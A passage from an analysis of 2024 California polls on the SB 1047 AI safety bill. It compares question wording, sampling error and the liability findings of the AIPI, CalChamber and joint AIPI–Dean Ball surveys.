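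Support for the liability item rose by 10 points, more than sampling error would explain. But support rose by 9 or 10 points on every element that appears in both the July topline and the August release: safety measures (74% to 83%), cybersecurity and protocols (73% to 83%), emergency shutdown (73% to 82%) and liability (70% to 80%). No obvious event would have raised Californians' support for all four by about the same amount in under four weeks. If a tenth of the August sample was unsure about liability, as a tenth was about the bill itself, support for liability among those with an opinion was 89%, the same as in July.

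A change in how AIPI ran the poll would fit this pattern. AIPI weighted the July poll by education, gender, race, 2020 vote and "survey engagement", according to its topline. Panels attract people who enjoy surveys, so weighting by engagement presumably gives more influence to less keen respondents, who may also be more likely to answer "not sure". AIPI didn't mention weighting in its August release. If it dropped or changed that adjustment, recruited more engaged people, or made the "not sure" button less prominent, fewer respondents would have answered "not sure" across the questions.

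The population may have changed too. The July topline describes the sample as "California respondents", while both releases refer to "California voters". Voters tend to have more opinions about politics than adults in general. AIPI's note on a September poll says it interviewed likely voters and weighted by the same five traits as in July. That poll had almost the same number of interviews but a margin of only 3.5 points, which implies an effective sample of about 784, so AIPI's samples evidently needed less correction as the summer went on.

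No published record confirms a change between July and August, and some results don't fit the explanation well. When AIPI again asked which side's arguments people agreed with, agreement with supporters rose from 57% to 70% while agreement with opponents stayed at 16%, so people who had been unsure seem to have moved to the supporters' side. Among Republicans, agreement with supporters rose from 42% to 64%. If a quarter of each sample was Republican, chance could account for a difference of about 14 points, so something else was probably involved. The August poll may have reached a different sort of Republican, or the new questions about Anthropic may have affected the answers if AIPI asked them first.

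The late August result is harder to attribute to sampling error, because support was 11 points higher than in July and the margin of error for that difference is about 7 points. But without the level of opposition, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from undecided people making up their minds. If 10% were unsure, support among those with an opinion was 78%, little different from July. If 22% were unsure, it was 90%, a large shift toward the bill.

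### Anthropic's proposals

By August the dispute had turned to amendments. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) had written to Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature made a long list of changes. AIPI tested several of them in its August poll and said in the headline of its release that Californians disagreed with Anthropic.

The largest change concerned pre-harm enforcement. Anthropic objected to penalties for an inadequate protocol before anyone had been hurt, arguing that nobody yet knew what a good protocol looked like. Its own protocol was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic also argued that a state agency with no experience of building such models might order precautions that did not work.

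Anthropic wanted to rely on deterrence instead. Developers would have to write and publish a protocol but could choose its contents. If a defect in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a criminal or terrorist had carried out the attack. Anthropic contrasted developers, which can train a model to refuse, with laptop makers, which have no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack.

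On liability for catastrophes, Anthropic was on the same side as most of AIPI's respondents. It proposed fault-based liability and rejected the trade associations' view that only whoever misuses an AI model should be liable.

AIPI reported that 69% of voters thought the bill should enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% agreed with what AIPI called Anthropic's framework, under which the bill would "only hold companies liable after catastrophic harm occurs". Among voters who chose one of these two positions, 80% favored enforcing standards before harm.

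As a summary of Anthropic's main idea, this was fair. The letter did ask legislators to focus the bill on companies that caused actual catastrophes. As a summary of the proposal, it left out a good deal. Anthropic would have let the state act before any harm in three situations:

- a developer failed to write, publish or implement a protocol;
- a developer made materially false statements about its protocol;
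- a model posed an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

Some respondents may have pictured the state standing by while a company released a plainly dangerous model, which Anthropic had not proposed. Nothing in the release indicates that respondents heard Anthropic's main argument, that premature standards might be the wrong ones. The question also made them choose between early enforcement and later liability, although the July bill provided for both. The 69% result is decent evidence that Californians disliked the idea of waiting for a disaster, but poor evidence of what they would have thought of Anthropic's version after reading a paragraph about it.

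AIPI's other questions matched Anthropic's letter to varying degrees. On whistleblowers, 69% wanted broad protection that included contractors, and 17% preferred to cover only direct employees and violations of the safety protocol. The narrower option is close to what Anthropic requested, although the company said it did not mean to limit existing protections under California's Labor Code. A smaller majority (56%) wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, and 16% wanted to remove it. Both figures were 3 points higher than in the July question about creating the division, and more than a quarter of respondents still had no view.

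The result on redactions did not fit AIPI's claim that voters wanted to keep the bill's existing provisions. Of those polled, 51% opposed letting companies redact their public safety protocols and 25% supported it. According to Anthropic's letter, the July bill required developers to file their protocols with the Frontier Model Division, and Anthropic proposed that they publish a version "redacted as appropriate". Respondents who opposed redactions wanted more openness than either the bill or Anthropic had offered.

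The release also described Anthropic as lobbying "against the passage" of the bill. The company had told Wicks it did not support the current text, but it had committed to supporting the bill if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic requested. Colson said voters rejected "removing pre-harm liability". That phrase blurs the main point in dispute, because Anthropic wanted to limit what the state could do before harm occurred but keep developers liable afterward.

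Ten days after AIPI finished interviewing, Wiener's amendments narrowed the penalties available before harm occurred but kept court orders. In its letter on the amended bill, Anthropic (2024) was still concerned about pre-harm enforcement through the audits and the Government Operations Agency. The final text thus fell between the two positions in AIPI's question, and the 69% who chose early enforcement had not said whether court orders without fines would satisfy them.

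## The California Chamber of Commerce poll of August 2024

CalChamber, which opposed SB 1047, promoted a survey conducted from 9 to 12 August 2024 in which 46% of likely voters opposed the bill, 28% supported it and 26% were neutral. An AIPI poll that ended four days before the survey began found 65% support. Sampling error cannot explain the 37-point gap in support, and opinion on an obscure bill is unlikely to move that far in a week. The two pollsters had described the bill in very different terms.

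The polling firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 people online. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Bold Decision partner Adam Rosenblatt (2024) reports a margin of error of 3.09 points, exactly what the formula for a simple random sample gives. He doesn't explain how the firm recruited respondents or whether it weighted their answers, so the true margin was probably wider. Opposition led by 18 points, so a wider margin hardly matters for the main result. The margin of error on that lead would be about 5 points for a simple random sample of 1,005, or about 8 for one of 400, the effective size of AIPI's early August poll.

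### The questionnaire

The memo gives the full wording of five questions. Rosenblatt calls them "key highlights", so the survey may have included others.

The first question asked how much people had heard recently about AI, and 42% said a lot, 45% some, 12% just a little and 2% nothing. People who had heard a lot about AI might still not have heard of SB 1047, and none of the five questions asked whether respondents knew about the bill. The second question asked for their general view of AI, which was positive for 33%, negative for 26% and neutral for 37%, with 4% unsure.

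The third question opened with arguments in favor of the AI industry. Respondents read that California had long led the world in technology, that many people believed AI would improve consumers' lives, and that unnamed experts thought AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. They were then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% said it was very or somewhat important.

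The memo gives no source for either estimate. The investment figure, which works out at $80 billion a year, is high but not absurd. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024), an article about an analysis by Encina Advisors, puts investment in the Bay Area's AI startups at $27.4 billion in 2023, and spending by established companies would add to that. The jobs figure of 11 million is hard to believe. Encina counted 111,259 jobs in one AI-related sector, about a hundredth of that number. California had roughly 18 million payroll jobs of every kind in 2024, so AI would have had to raise the state's total employment by around 60% in five years.

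The fourth question was about SB 1047. Respondents read that the bill would create "a new California state regulatory agency" to determine how companies can develop AI models, and that it would require "small startup companies" to pay potentially tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people say burdensome regulations like SB 1047 could lead companies to leave California or the country and take investment and jobs with them.

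Respondents had already read about the same two benefits, investment and jobs, in the third question. Most had just said that California's lead in AI was important, and people tend to keep their answers consistent. Rosenblatt did not report results for a separate group that was not shown the jobs estimate, so nobody can tell how much the estimate added to the opposition.

Of the respondents, 21% strongly opposed the bill, 25% somewhat opposed it, and 11% strongly supported it. The published answers include no "not sure" option, so the 26% who chose "neutral" probably include people who were unsure. Among those who took a side, 38% supported the bill.

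On the fifth question, 51% of respondents said policies for safe and responsible AI were best addressed at the federal level, 25% said the state level, and 24% were unsure. A person can prefer a federal law without wanting California to wait for one. AIPI got a different result from a differently worded question in a later poll it ran jointly with an economist who opposed the bill.

Rosenblatt's summary goes beyond these answers in saying that voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hold back innovation and hurt jobs and the economy. None of the five questions asked respondents whether they had that concern. Respondents read that other people had it, and 46% then opposed the bill.

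### The question against the text of the bill

When the interviews took place, the current version of SB 1047 was that of 3 July. The poll question correctly described the possible size of fines under that version, but its description of the new state body was only partly accurate, and it misstated who would pay the fines and for what.

The July version of SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models and, under it, a Frontier Model Division. It is fair to call these a "regulatory agency" for short. The division could have charged developers fees and issued regulations changing which models the law covered, but it would not have determined how companies developed them. Developers would have written their own safety protocols and would have had to "consider" guidance from the division and other bodies, such as the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The division's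 guidance might still have influenced court cases, since the division would also have proposed jury instructions for cases under the law.

The fines in the question follow from the bill's caps, which were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one for a model at the $100 million cost threshold. A first fine of $20 million would have required a model that cost at least $200 million. The question was accurate in not making harm a condition of the fines, because the July text allowed penalties before any harm occurred.

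"Small startup companies" is the least defensible phrase in the question, because a company that spends more than $100 million on computing power for one model is not small. Brookings said that potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill was that it directly applied to startups, small businesses and academics.

The July text partly supported the claim. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model became a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. The amendments of 15 August, three days after the last interview, added the $10 million minimum that Calvin describes. From 2027 the division could also have lowered the operations threshold. So the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was right in a narrow sense to say that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", a statement that Brookings lists among the misrepresentations.

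In practice, though, the number of operations roughly determined the cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, which is also more than a small startup could spend. Assuming a court counted only the company's own computing costs, the maximum penalty on that amount would have been $3 million for a first violation and $9 million for a later one, both less than "tens of millions".

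CalChamber made a different argument about startups when it lobbied legislators. Its *Floor Alert* (2024), dated 23 August, warned that the bill's impact would "flow downstream" because startups would lose the chance to build on the most capable models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a separate national organization, raised a similar concern about open-source models in a letter to Newsom the day before. This objection is serious, but it concerns large developers withholding their models and does not depend on the state fining any startup.

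Nothing in the July text matches "orders from state bureaucrats". Neither the board nor the division would have had the power to give orders to individual developers. A developer would have risked a penalty for violating duties written into the bill itself, and the Attorney General would have had to prove the violation in court. A judge could have ordered a developer to change or shut down a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The division would have written guidance on what a governor might order in a declared AI emergency, but the bill set no fines for ignoring that guidance.

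The last statement is accurate in that some people did say companies would leave. The Encina analysis predicted that substantial parts of California's AI-related industries would close or move away. But a developer would have gained little by moving, since the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. Researchers at leading AI companies dismissed the prediction when The American Prospect asked about it, and one called it "complete nonsense".

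The question's first statement also became less accurate within days. According to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener's mid-August amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division. CalChamber (2024) had complained about "a totally new regulatory body" on 9 August, the first day of interviews, but its floor alert two weeks later did not include this complaint. When CalChamber promoted the poll at the end of the month, the bill still provided for a new state body, but a narrower one. According to Brookings, this Board of Frontier Models would have updated the thresholds for covered models and issued technical guidance.

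### No mention of harm or liability

The SB 1047 question does not contain the words "harm", "safety" or "liable". Respondents were told that the state would regulate AI models and fine companies, but not what the rules were supposed to prevent. In an article of 9 August, CalChamber had complained that the bill "focuses almost exclusively on developer liability", so the question left out what CalChamber itself saw as the bill's main subject.

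The 46% therefore doesn't show that people oppose liability for catastrophic harms. People can object to fining small startups for disobeying officials and still want a large developer to pay if its carelessness lets criminals black out a city. Some Republicans in AIPI's July poll likewise supported such liability but not the bill.

### Push poll or loaded question

Wiener called CalChamber's question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Teri Olle, whose organization sponsored the bill, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". Both had an interest in discrediting it, but the unaffiliated Democratic strategist who thought AIPI's wording fairer also told The American Prospect that the question was "really badly biased" and that 46% opposition was surprisingly low.

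Denise Davis, replying for CalChamber, said the question came directly from language in the bill and pointed to the text on financial penalties. That text supports the amount of the fines but not "small startup companies" or "orders from state bureaucrats", the two phrases that did most to make the fines sound unfair. Rosenblatt had not commented when the article was published.

Pollsters use the term "push poll" more narrowly than people in politics do. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for pollsters in the United States, defines push polls as political telemarketing disguised as research (AAPOR, 2022). The callers want to persuade large numbers of voters and have little interest in the answers. They may contact many thousands of people, ask only one or a few questions, and hide who they are.

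Legitimate campaigns also test negative messages, and AAPOR lists signs that distinguish message testing from push polls. A genuine survey usually has 400 to 1,500 interviews, more than a few questions, a random sample of voters and questions about respondents' backgrounds. It also usually mentions both sides of an issue.

The CalChamber poll was a genuine survey by most of these signs. Bold Decision put its name on the poll and published its dates, sample size and wording. The 1,005 interviews fall within AAPOR's range and were too few to sway opinion much in a state with more than 22 million registered voters. Two signs suggest otherwise, since the question gave only one side and the memo doesn't describe a random sample. The second is weak evidence, because AIPI and YouGov also used online panels.

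The poll was a real survey with a loaded question, one whose wording pushes respondents toward a particular answer. Wiener was wrong to call it a push poll but had good grounds for objecting to the wording. AAPOR judges message tests by whether they include "any false or misleading statements", and the question's statements about startups and orders both fail that standard.

A message test also needs a baseline to measure how persuasive the arguments are. Bold Decision could have asked about the bill with a neutral description, then presented CalChamber's arguments and asked again. The memo reports only the responses given after the arguments, under a heading that presents them as the level of opposition to SB 1047.

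### The case for telling voters about costs

CalChamber could fairly complain that the sponsors' polls left out what the bill might cost, since voters deciding on a real ballot measure would hear about that. The Binder poll mentioned blackouts and biological weapons but no costs, while CalChamber's poll mentioned costs but not those harms. Any criticism that the 46% opposition is only a reaction to one side's case therefore applies in much the same way to the 77% support.

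AIPI's July poll helps separate the effect of mentioning costs from the effect of leaving out everything else. The table compares what respondents learned in each poll before giving their opinion.

| | David Binder Research, May | AIPI, July | Bold Decision, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Financial disruption, blackouts, biological weapons | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | None |
| Companies' duties | Test, add safeguards | Test, take precautions | Carry out officials' orders |
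| Costs | None | Less innovation, red tape, companies leaving, small developers hit hardest | Fines on startups, companies leaving, lost investment and jobs |
| Support | 77% | 59% | 28% |
| Opposition | Not in the memo | 20% | 46% |

AIPI told Californians the bill's purpose along with most of the economic objections that CalChamber used, and supporters still outnumbered opponents by almost three to one. The two polls had different samples and answer options, so the comparison is not an experiment, but it suggests that CalChamber's result depended on leaving out the dangers and adding the false claims about startups and orders.

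The sponsors' description of the bill was incomplete but mostly true, while CalChamber's question included false statements about it. CalChamber could instead have told respondents that the largest developers might face penalties of $10 million or more, that startups might lose access to the best models, and that some companies might leave the state. These statements were defensible, and a poll that included them would have been harder to dismiss.

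### How the result reached Politico

CalChamber promoted the poll just before the final floor votes at the end of August, more than two weeks after the interviews. It got the result into Politico's California newsletter, which The American Prospect described as influencing opinion. CalChamber had not yet published the full results. It added them later, in the afternoon or evening, without drawing attention to the change.

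The newsletter noted that other polls had found sharply different views, but readers that morning could not look up CalChamber's question to see why. Garrison Lovely obtained the wording and published it in the Prospect on 28 August, the day the Assembly passed the bill. Lovely had received no answers from the newsletter to his questions by then.

CalChamber appears to have made little use of the poll after that. On 6 September, CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2024) argued to Newsom at length that the bill would discourage innovation, drive investment to other tech hubs and reduce state revenue. The letter quoted Nancy Pelosi and Newsom's own remarks at a Berkeley symposium but did not mention the poll.

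## The joint poll by the AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball

By September 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047 each had a poll that the other side distrusted. Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute, and Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had criticized the bill the week it was introduced, then wrote a questionnaire together. In their poll, 62% of likely California voters supported SB 1047 and 25% opposed it.

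AIPI presented the collaboration as a response to criticism of earlier polls that had found wide support. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous accounts from the bill's supporters, describes it as their answer to CalChamber's poll. Both explanations may be true. The American Prospect had called AIPI "a pro-regulation polling shop", and critics could hardly dismiss the poll's results on those grounds if one of them had helped write the questions. Ball's reasons are less clear because the release doesn't quote him, but taking part gave him a say in how the case against the bill was worded for voters.

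The poll surveyed 1,018 likely voters through online panels on 13 and 14 September, when the bill was already on Newsom's desk. Its margin of error was 3.5 points, which was typical for a California survey at the time. The Public Policy Institute of California's *Californians and Their Government* (2024) reported 3.7 points for 1,071 likely voters. The institute offered interviews in Spanish, while the joint poll was in English only.

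### Dean Ball's objections to the bill

Ball was a research fellow at the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University and wrote the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. The headline of AIPI's release calls him an economist. His biography in the release describes a career in policy research and management, including jobs at the Hoover Institution and the Manhattan Institute.

Dean Ball's first article on the bill, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in Hyperdimensional in February, argued that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Ball also doubted that any developer could rule out misuse. As an example, he had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write an email for someone posing as the IT director of a wastewater plant, asking all employees to reset their passwords. The request looked innocent, but a hacker could have added a malicious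 link to the email and used it to break into the plant.

By June, Ball was arguing that California should not make such rules at all. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) proposed that Congress bar states from regulating how companies develop AI models. They thought California's views on risk might not match the country's, and that differing state rules would create a "patchwork". Ball later helped draft a federal bill along these lines, which From the New World announced in *Making SB 1047 Illegal*.

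Ball and Rozenshtein wanted courts to presume that users were responsible for what they did with a model, though an injured person could overturn that presumption with evidence against the developer. They argued that people can usually tell whether a car crashed because the brakes failed or because the driver was looking at a phone, but that nobody yet had a comparable sense of when an AI model had failed. Ball therefore disagreed with the bill's supporters about liability for catastrophes as well as about red tape.

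### The main question and the final bill

The main question was nearly 150 words long. It opened with the bill's official name, which includes the words "safe", "secure" and "innovation". AIPI's July question had used only the bill's number, so the name may have slightly increased support for SB 1047.

Respondents read that developers of large models in California would have to implement safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance. They also read that a new state board would regulate the models and that the Attorney General could bring civil actions for violations. This description was loosely worded in places but broadly matched the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

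Developers would have hired independent auditors, not conducted the audits themselves. "Certifying" was closer to the spring version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes as requiring "annual certification reports", while the final text called for an annual statement of compliance. The phrase "in California" could have suggested that only local companies had to comply. Ball himself thought the bill reached much further, and said in a podcast after the veto that employing a single person in the state would have been enough to bring a company under it (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*).

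The description of the board was the least accurate part. The Board of Frontier Models would have reserved one seat for the open-source community and one for the AI industry. It would mainly have approved the Government Operations Agency's guidance and its regulations on audits and on which models the law covered. It could not have approved or banned individual models. A new state office had been the least popular element of the bill in AIPI's July poll, so the exaggeration probably didn't help SB 1047.

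Respondents were not told that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, or what the Attorney General could win in court. The question also did not mention liability for a catastrophe. It mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons only in the supporters' argument, as reasons for precautions. So someone who answered "support" might have been picturing a modest fine for a missed audit.

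This was a large omission, given how Ball himself read the bill. On the podcast, he agreed with Rozenshtein's summary of SB 1047 as a kind of negligence law that the state could enforce even before anyone was hurt. He added that nobody knew what "reasonable care" or "materially enabled" would mean for such new technology. Voters heard neither the negligence idea nor this objection, so the 62% figure measures support for safety rules backed by state lawsuits and is at best indirect evidence of their views on catastrophe liability.

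The opponents' argument was 37 words long and the supporters' was 39. The supporters' argument came last, whereas in July the opponents' had. The supporters' argument had barely changed since July, but the opponents' was new. Instead of reading about red tape and companies leaving, respondents read that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research.

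In that argument, a developer facing liability may decide not to release an open model because it cannot see what strangers do with it. Startups and researchers then lose a free alternative to the largest companies' products, and those companies gain power. Respondents read the conclusion without most of this reasoning, and many had probably never heard of an open-source model. CalChamber's warning about lost jobs was easier to understand. Ball may have chosen the argument he found most convincing over the one most likely to win votes.

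### From 62% to 48%

Support for the bill's side was lower in two later questions. One asked voters whose arguments they agreed with more, and its version of the opponents' arguments added the claims that laws should deal with current harms and that long-term risks were a national matter. The other named prominent people and groups on each side. In the table, "Neither" is 100% minus the two sides' shares, and the last column excludes the voters in that group.

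| Question | Supporters' side | Opponents' side | Neither | Supporters' share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose SB 1047 | 62% | 25% | 13% | 71% |
| Which side's arguments | 54% | 28% | 18% | 66% |
| Which side, with names | 48% | 33% | 19% | 59% |

The same respondents answered all three questions, so differences between samples cannot explain the fall. At least 14% of them supported the bill and then did not side with its named supporters. Opponents gained a net 8 points and the "neither" group 6.

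The later questions were not about support for the bill, so they do not show that support fell to 48%. A voter can find the critics' argument about open-source AI stronger and still want the bill signed. People may also become less sure of their views after reading several sets of arguments. To measure the effect of each framing, the pollster would have had to randomly split the sample and ask each group about the bill after a different introduction.

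The names may have mattered, particularly to Democrats. Supporters included Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Los Angeles Times and a large union. Critics included two Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco mayor London Breed. Among Democrats, agreement with supporters fell from 61% on the question about arguments to 50% on the question with names, while among Republicans it went from 46% to 47%. Democrats who trusted Pelosi or disliked Musk would produce this pattern. But the question with names also introduced new arguments about burdensome rules, vague language and harm to startups, so the drop cannot be attributed to the names alone.

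AIPI's list of the critics named in the joint poll does not include Google, Meta or OpenAI. Two-thirds of voters in the Binder poll distrusted AI companies on safety, so naming the companies that opposed the bill might have increased support for it.

Another question tested Ball's main objection more directly. Asked what concerned them more, 54% chose malicious use of AI by bad actors and 31% chose the concentration of power in Big Tech and closed models. This suggests that voters took misuse seriously, but it doesn't show who they thought should pay when misuse causes harm.

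### Should California or Congress regulate AI?

Three of the polls asked whether California should take the lead on AI, and their results seem to contradict one another:

| | AIPI, July | Bold Decision, August | Joint poll, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer favoring state action | California should lead on regulating AI: 57% | At a state level: 25% | California should take the lead if Congress remains inactive: 47% |
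| Alternative | California should avoid harsh regulations on AI: 16% | At a federal level: 51% | Only the federal government should handle AI regulation: 34% |
| Neither or unsure | 27% | 24% | 19% |

In July, AIPI asked Californians to choose between leading on regulation and avoiding "harsh regulations", and few people want regulations to be harsh. The question was not about state and federal power, and neither answer fitted someone who preferred a federal law or a mild state one.

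CalChamber's pollster asked where policies for safe and responsible AI were "best addressed". A voter who assumed Congress would act might reasonably answer "at a federal level", because AI companies operate across the country. Rosenblatt put the result under a heading saying that Californians wanted the federal government, "not California", to set AI policy. The pollster did not ask what California should do until Congress acted. The question also came right after the loaded one on SB 1047, in which respondents had read about state bureaucrats fining startups.

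The joint poll did ask whether California should act in the meantime, so the same person could tell CalChamber's pollster that federal policy is best and tell AIPI that California should act if Congress does not. The wording of the alternative also mattered. It said that "only" the federal government should handle AI regulation, which went further than Ball had. He and Rozenshtein wanted to keep states from regulating the development of models but would have let them regulate many uses, such as AI in hiring. But the federal option included a reason, the need to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws, and the California option did not.

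Even the condition about Congress was open to dispute. Ball and Rozenshtein had argued that Congress's failure to regulate models might be "a deliberate choice", in which case California would be overriding a national decision rather than filling a gap. They also worried that one state would decide for everyone else, which a poll of Californians cannot address. The sponsors' national YouGov poll comes closer, but its respondents heard only one side. Newsom accepted the condition, writing in his veto message (reprinted in thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*) that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

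Many voters may want both state and federal regulation of AI. In 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Common Sense Media campaigns on children's safety online, and its poll was national, so the figure isn't directly comparable. It still suggests that "both" would have been a popular answer in 2024, but none of the three California polls reported results for that answer.

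### What joint drafting changed

Astral Codex Ten calls the poll an "adversarial collaboration", a study designed jointly by people who disagree. Critics had reason to suspect AIPI's wording, but writing the question with Ball, one of those critics, seems to have made little difference to the main result. Among respondents with an opinion, 71% supported the bill, compared with 75% in AIPI's July poll and 72% in early August.

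The question about arguments changed more. In July, respondents who took a side agreed with supporters by 78% to 22%. In the joint poll the split was 66% to 34%, a 12-point difference that is about twice what sampling error would explain. The two samples may have differed in other ways, but the most likely reason is that a critic of the bill made a better case against it than AIPI had. AIPI's earlier versions of the question probably understated how persuasive the opposition could be.

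A survey by USC and its partners in the same two weeks described SB 1047 in a few words, gave no arguments, and found 57% support and 15% opposition. The joint poll, which presented arguments from both sides, found 5 points more support and 10 points more opposition. Hearing the arguments seems to have moved some undecided people to each side, with somewhat more of them turning against the bill.

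The release states that Colson and Ball developed the questions together but does not mention a role for Ball in choosing the panel or weighting the answers. If AIPI's panels attracted people unusually worried about AI, fair wording would not have corrected for that. Ball represented only some of the bill's opponents. CalChamber had no part in the poll, and the main question left out its main argument, that companies and jobs would leave the state.

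AIPI also published the release, with the headline claim that 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it. That is correct for the main question, but the ratio fell to 1.9 when the question presented arguments and 1.5 when it named specific people or groups. The release reports those results too, though an opponent might have put the 48% figure in the headline instead.

Ball said little about the poll afterward. He did not mention it on the podcast, where he praised the bill's requirement to publish safety plans and said that audits and whistleblower protections might be worth passing separately. After the veto, he wrote *What Comes After SB 1047?* for Hyperdimensional, which Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. He warned supporters against allying with unions and other critics of technology, though he conceded that "given public sentiment about AI" this might be their easiest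 path. He evidently accepted that the public was wary of AI but did not treat this as a reason to pass SB 1047. He also observed that some of the actors who campaigned for the bill dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI, which may also have been true of some of the 62%.

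## Liability for catastrophes and for everyday harms compared

The liability questions in polls on SB 1047 covered only catastrophes, so the answers don't separate people who dislike AI in general from people who fear catastrophes in particular. Both groups might want developers to pay for a biological attack. People who dislike AI might also want them to pay for any other harm their models do, including scams and bad advice, which might matter much less to people who mainly fear catastrophes.

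In a national AIPI poll from February 2024, 66% of respondents supported making companies liable for a deepfake robocall and 67% for help in making a virus. This near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks because support for liability over political deepfakes varied by 18 points depending on how AIPI worded the question.

### Questions that named no harm

AIPI asked about liability twice in 2023 without specifying the type of harm. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters nationwide for AIPI from 2 to 6 September. AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 73% thought AI companies should be liable for harms from technology they create, and 11% thought they should not.

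On 25 and 26 October, AIPI and Encode Justice, which later sponsored SB 1047, surveyed 1,105 Californians. Support was lower than in the national survey, with 63% in favor and 14% opposed, according to AIPI's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*. Among those with an opinion, support was 82% in California and 87% nationally.

Respondents had to supply their own examples of harm. One might have pictured a chatbot giving bad medical advice, and another a self-driving car crash or a terrorist attack. The results are best read as a measure of people's general attitude to AI companies and a rough baseline for questions that name a harm.

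Asking about catastrophic harms did not raise support for liability much above October's 63%. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 70% of Californians backed liability for such harms, a difference of 7 points with a margin of error of 6.8 points. The July respondents had also just read about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Deepfakes and a virus in the same poll

AIPI interviewed 1,103 voters nationwide on 12 February 2024, five days after Wiener introduced SB 1047. The margin of error was 4.6 points. The same people answered questions about several harms, so differences between their answers cannot come from differences between samples.

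Two recent events shaped the questionnaire. In January, New Hampshire residents received robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake*, reported that a voice-fraud detection company had traced the audio to software from the developer ElevenLabs, and that ElevenLabs had suspended the user who made it. OpenAI had also published a study of how much its models increased the risk of bioterrorism, and AIPI described this study to respondents.

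The table gives the liability results from the AI Policy Institute's release, with "Neither" again calculated as the remainder.

| Companies should be liable for | Yes | No | Neither | Yes, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake political content made with their models | 84% | 4% | 12% | 95% |
| Deepfake political content, under new legislation | 70% | 13% | 17% | 84% |
| The New Hampshire robocall (ElevenLabs) | 66% | 14% | 20% | 83% |
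| Scams and deceptive political tactics | 75% | Not in the release | Not in the release | Not in the release |
| Help in making a virus | 67% | 13% | 20% | 84% |

Three of these questions concerned political deepfakes, and support ranged from 66% to 84%. The virus result falls inside that range. It is 17 points below the result for fake political content in general, which would suggest that voters care much more about liability for deepfakes, but it does not differ from the robocall result. Chance does not explain the spread among the deepfake results, because for results around 70%, a gap of more than about 6 points would be unusual even between two separate samples of this size.

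The wording probably explains the differences in support. The 84% agreed with a general principle, while the 70% supported legislation, and some people who think a company should answer for harm may distrust new laws. The question about the robocall named a company that many respondents had probably never heard of, and somebody else had obviously done wrong in that incident. These explanations are guesses, since AIPI did not give different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups.

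Scams are the clearest everyday harm in the poll, because they take money from individuals. But AIPI combined them with "deceptive political tactics", so the 75% cannot be split between the two. The robocall is a less typical everyday harm because its maker tried to influence a statewide primary, though it was far less severe than a critical harm under SB 1047.

The virus question is also an imperfect measure of opinion on catastrophe liability. AIPI asked about an individual who uses a model "to assist in creating a virus". This wording is much broader than the bill's definition of critical harm, because it covers even trivial help and does not specify whether the virus escapes or kills anyone.

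It is also unclear which alternative respondents rejected. Near the top of its release, the AI Policy Institute reported that 13% thought "just the individual" should be liable, but further down it reported that the same 13% thought "the company should not be held liable". If respondents read the version about the individual, AIPI had reminded them that a criminal was to blame, and two-thirds still wanted the company to be liable. That would be direct evidence against CalChamber's view that only the misuser should answer for the damage. If they read the other version, some may not have thought about the criminal at all.

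The release contains a clearer mistake about ElevenLabs. Its opening paragraph says "more than 80%" supported holding the company liable, but the detailed results give 66%. The higher figure may come from the general question on fake political content. Readers who saw only the opening would have thought that far more voters supported liability for the robocall than for the virus.

None of AIPI's paraphrases of the questions mentioned whether the company had taken precautions. Taken literally, the questions were all about strict liability, so the comparison between harms is fair in that respect.

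### The dangers people put first

Polls on priorities seem to show more concern about catastrophes than about everyday harms. In AIPI's September 2023 survey, 46% of voters preferred to focus on "powerful unknown threats", 22% preferred "weaker known near term threats", and a third chose neither. The wording favors the first answer, because few people would choose to focus on the weaker of two threats.

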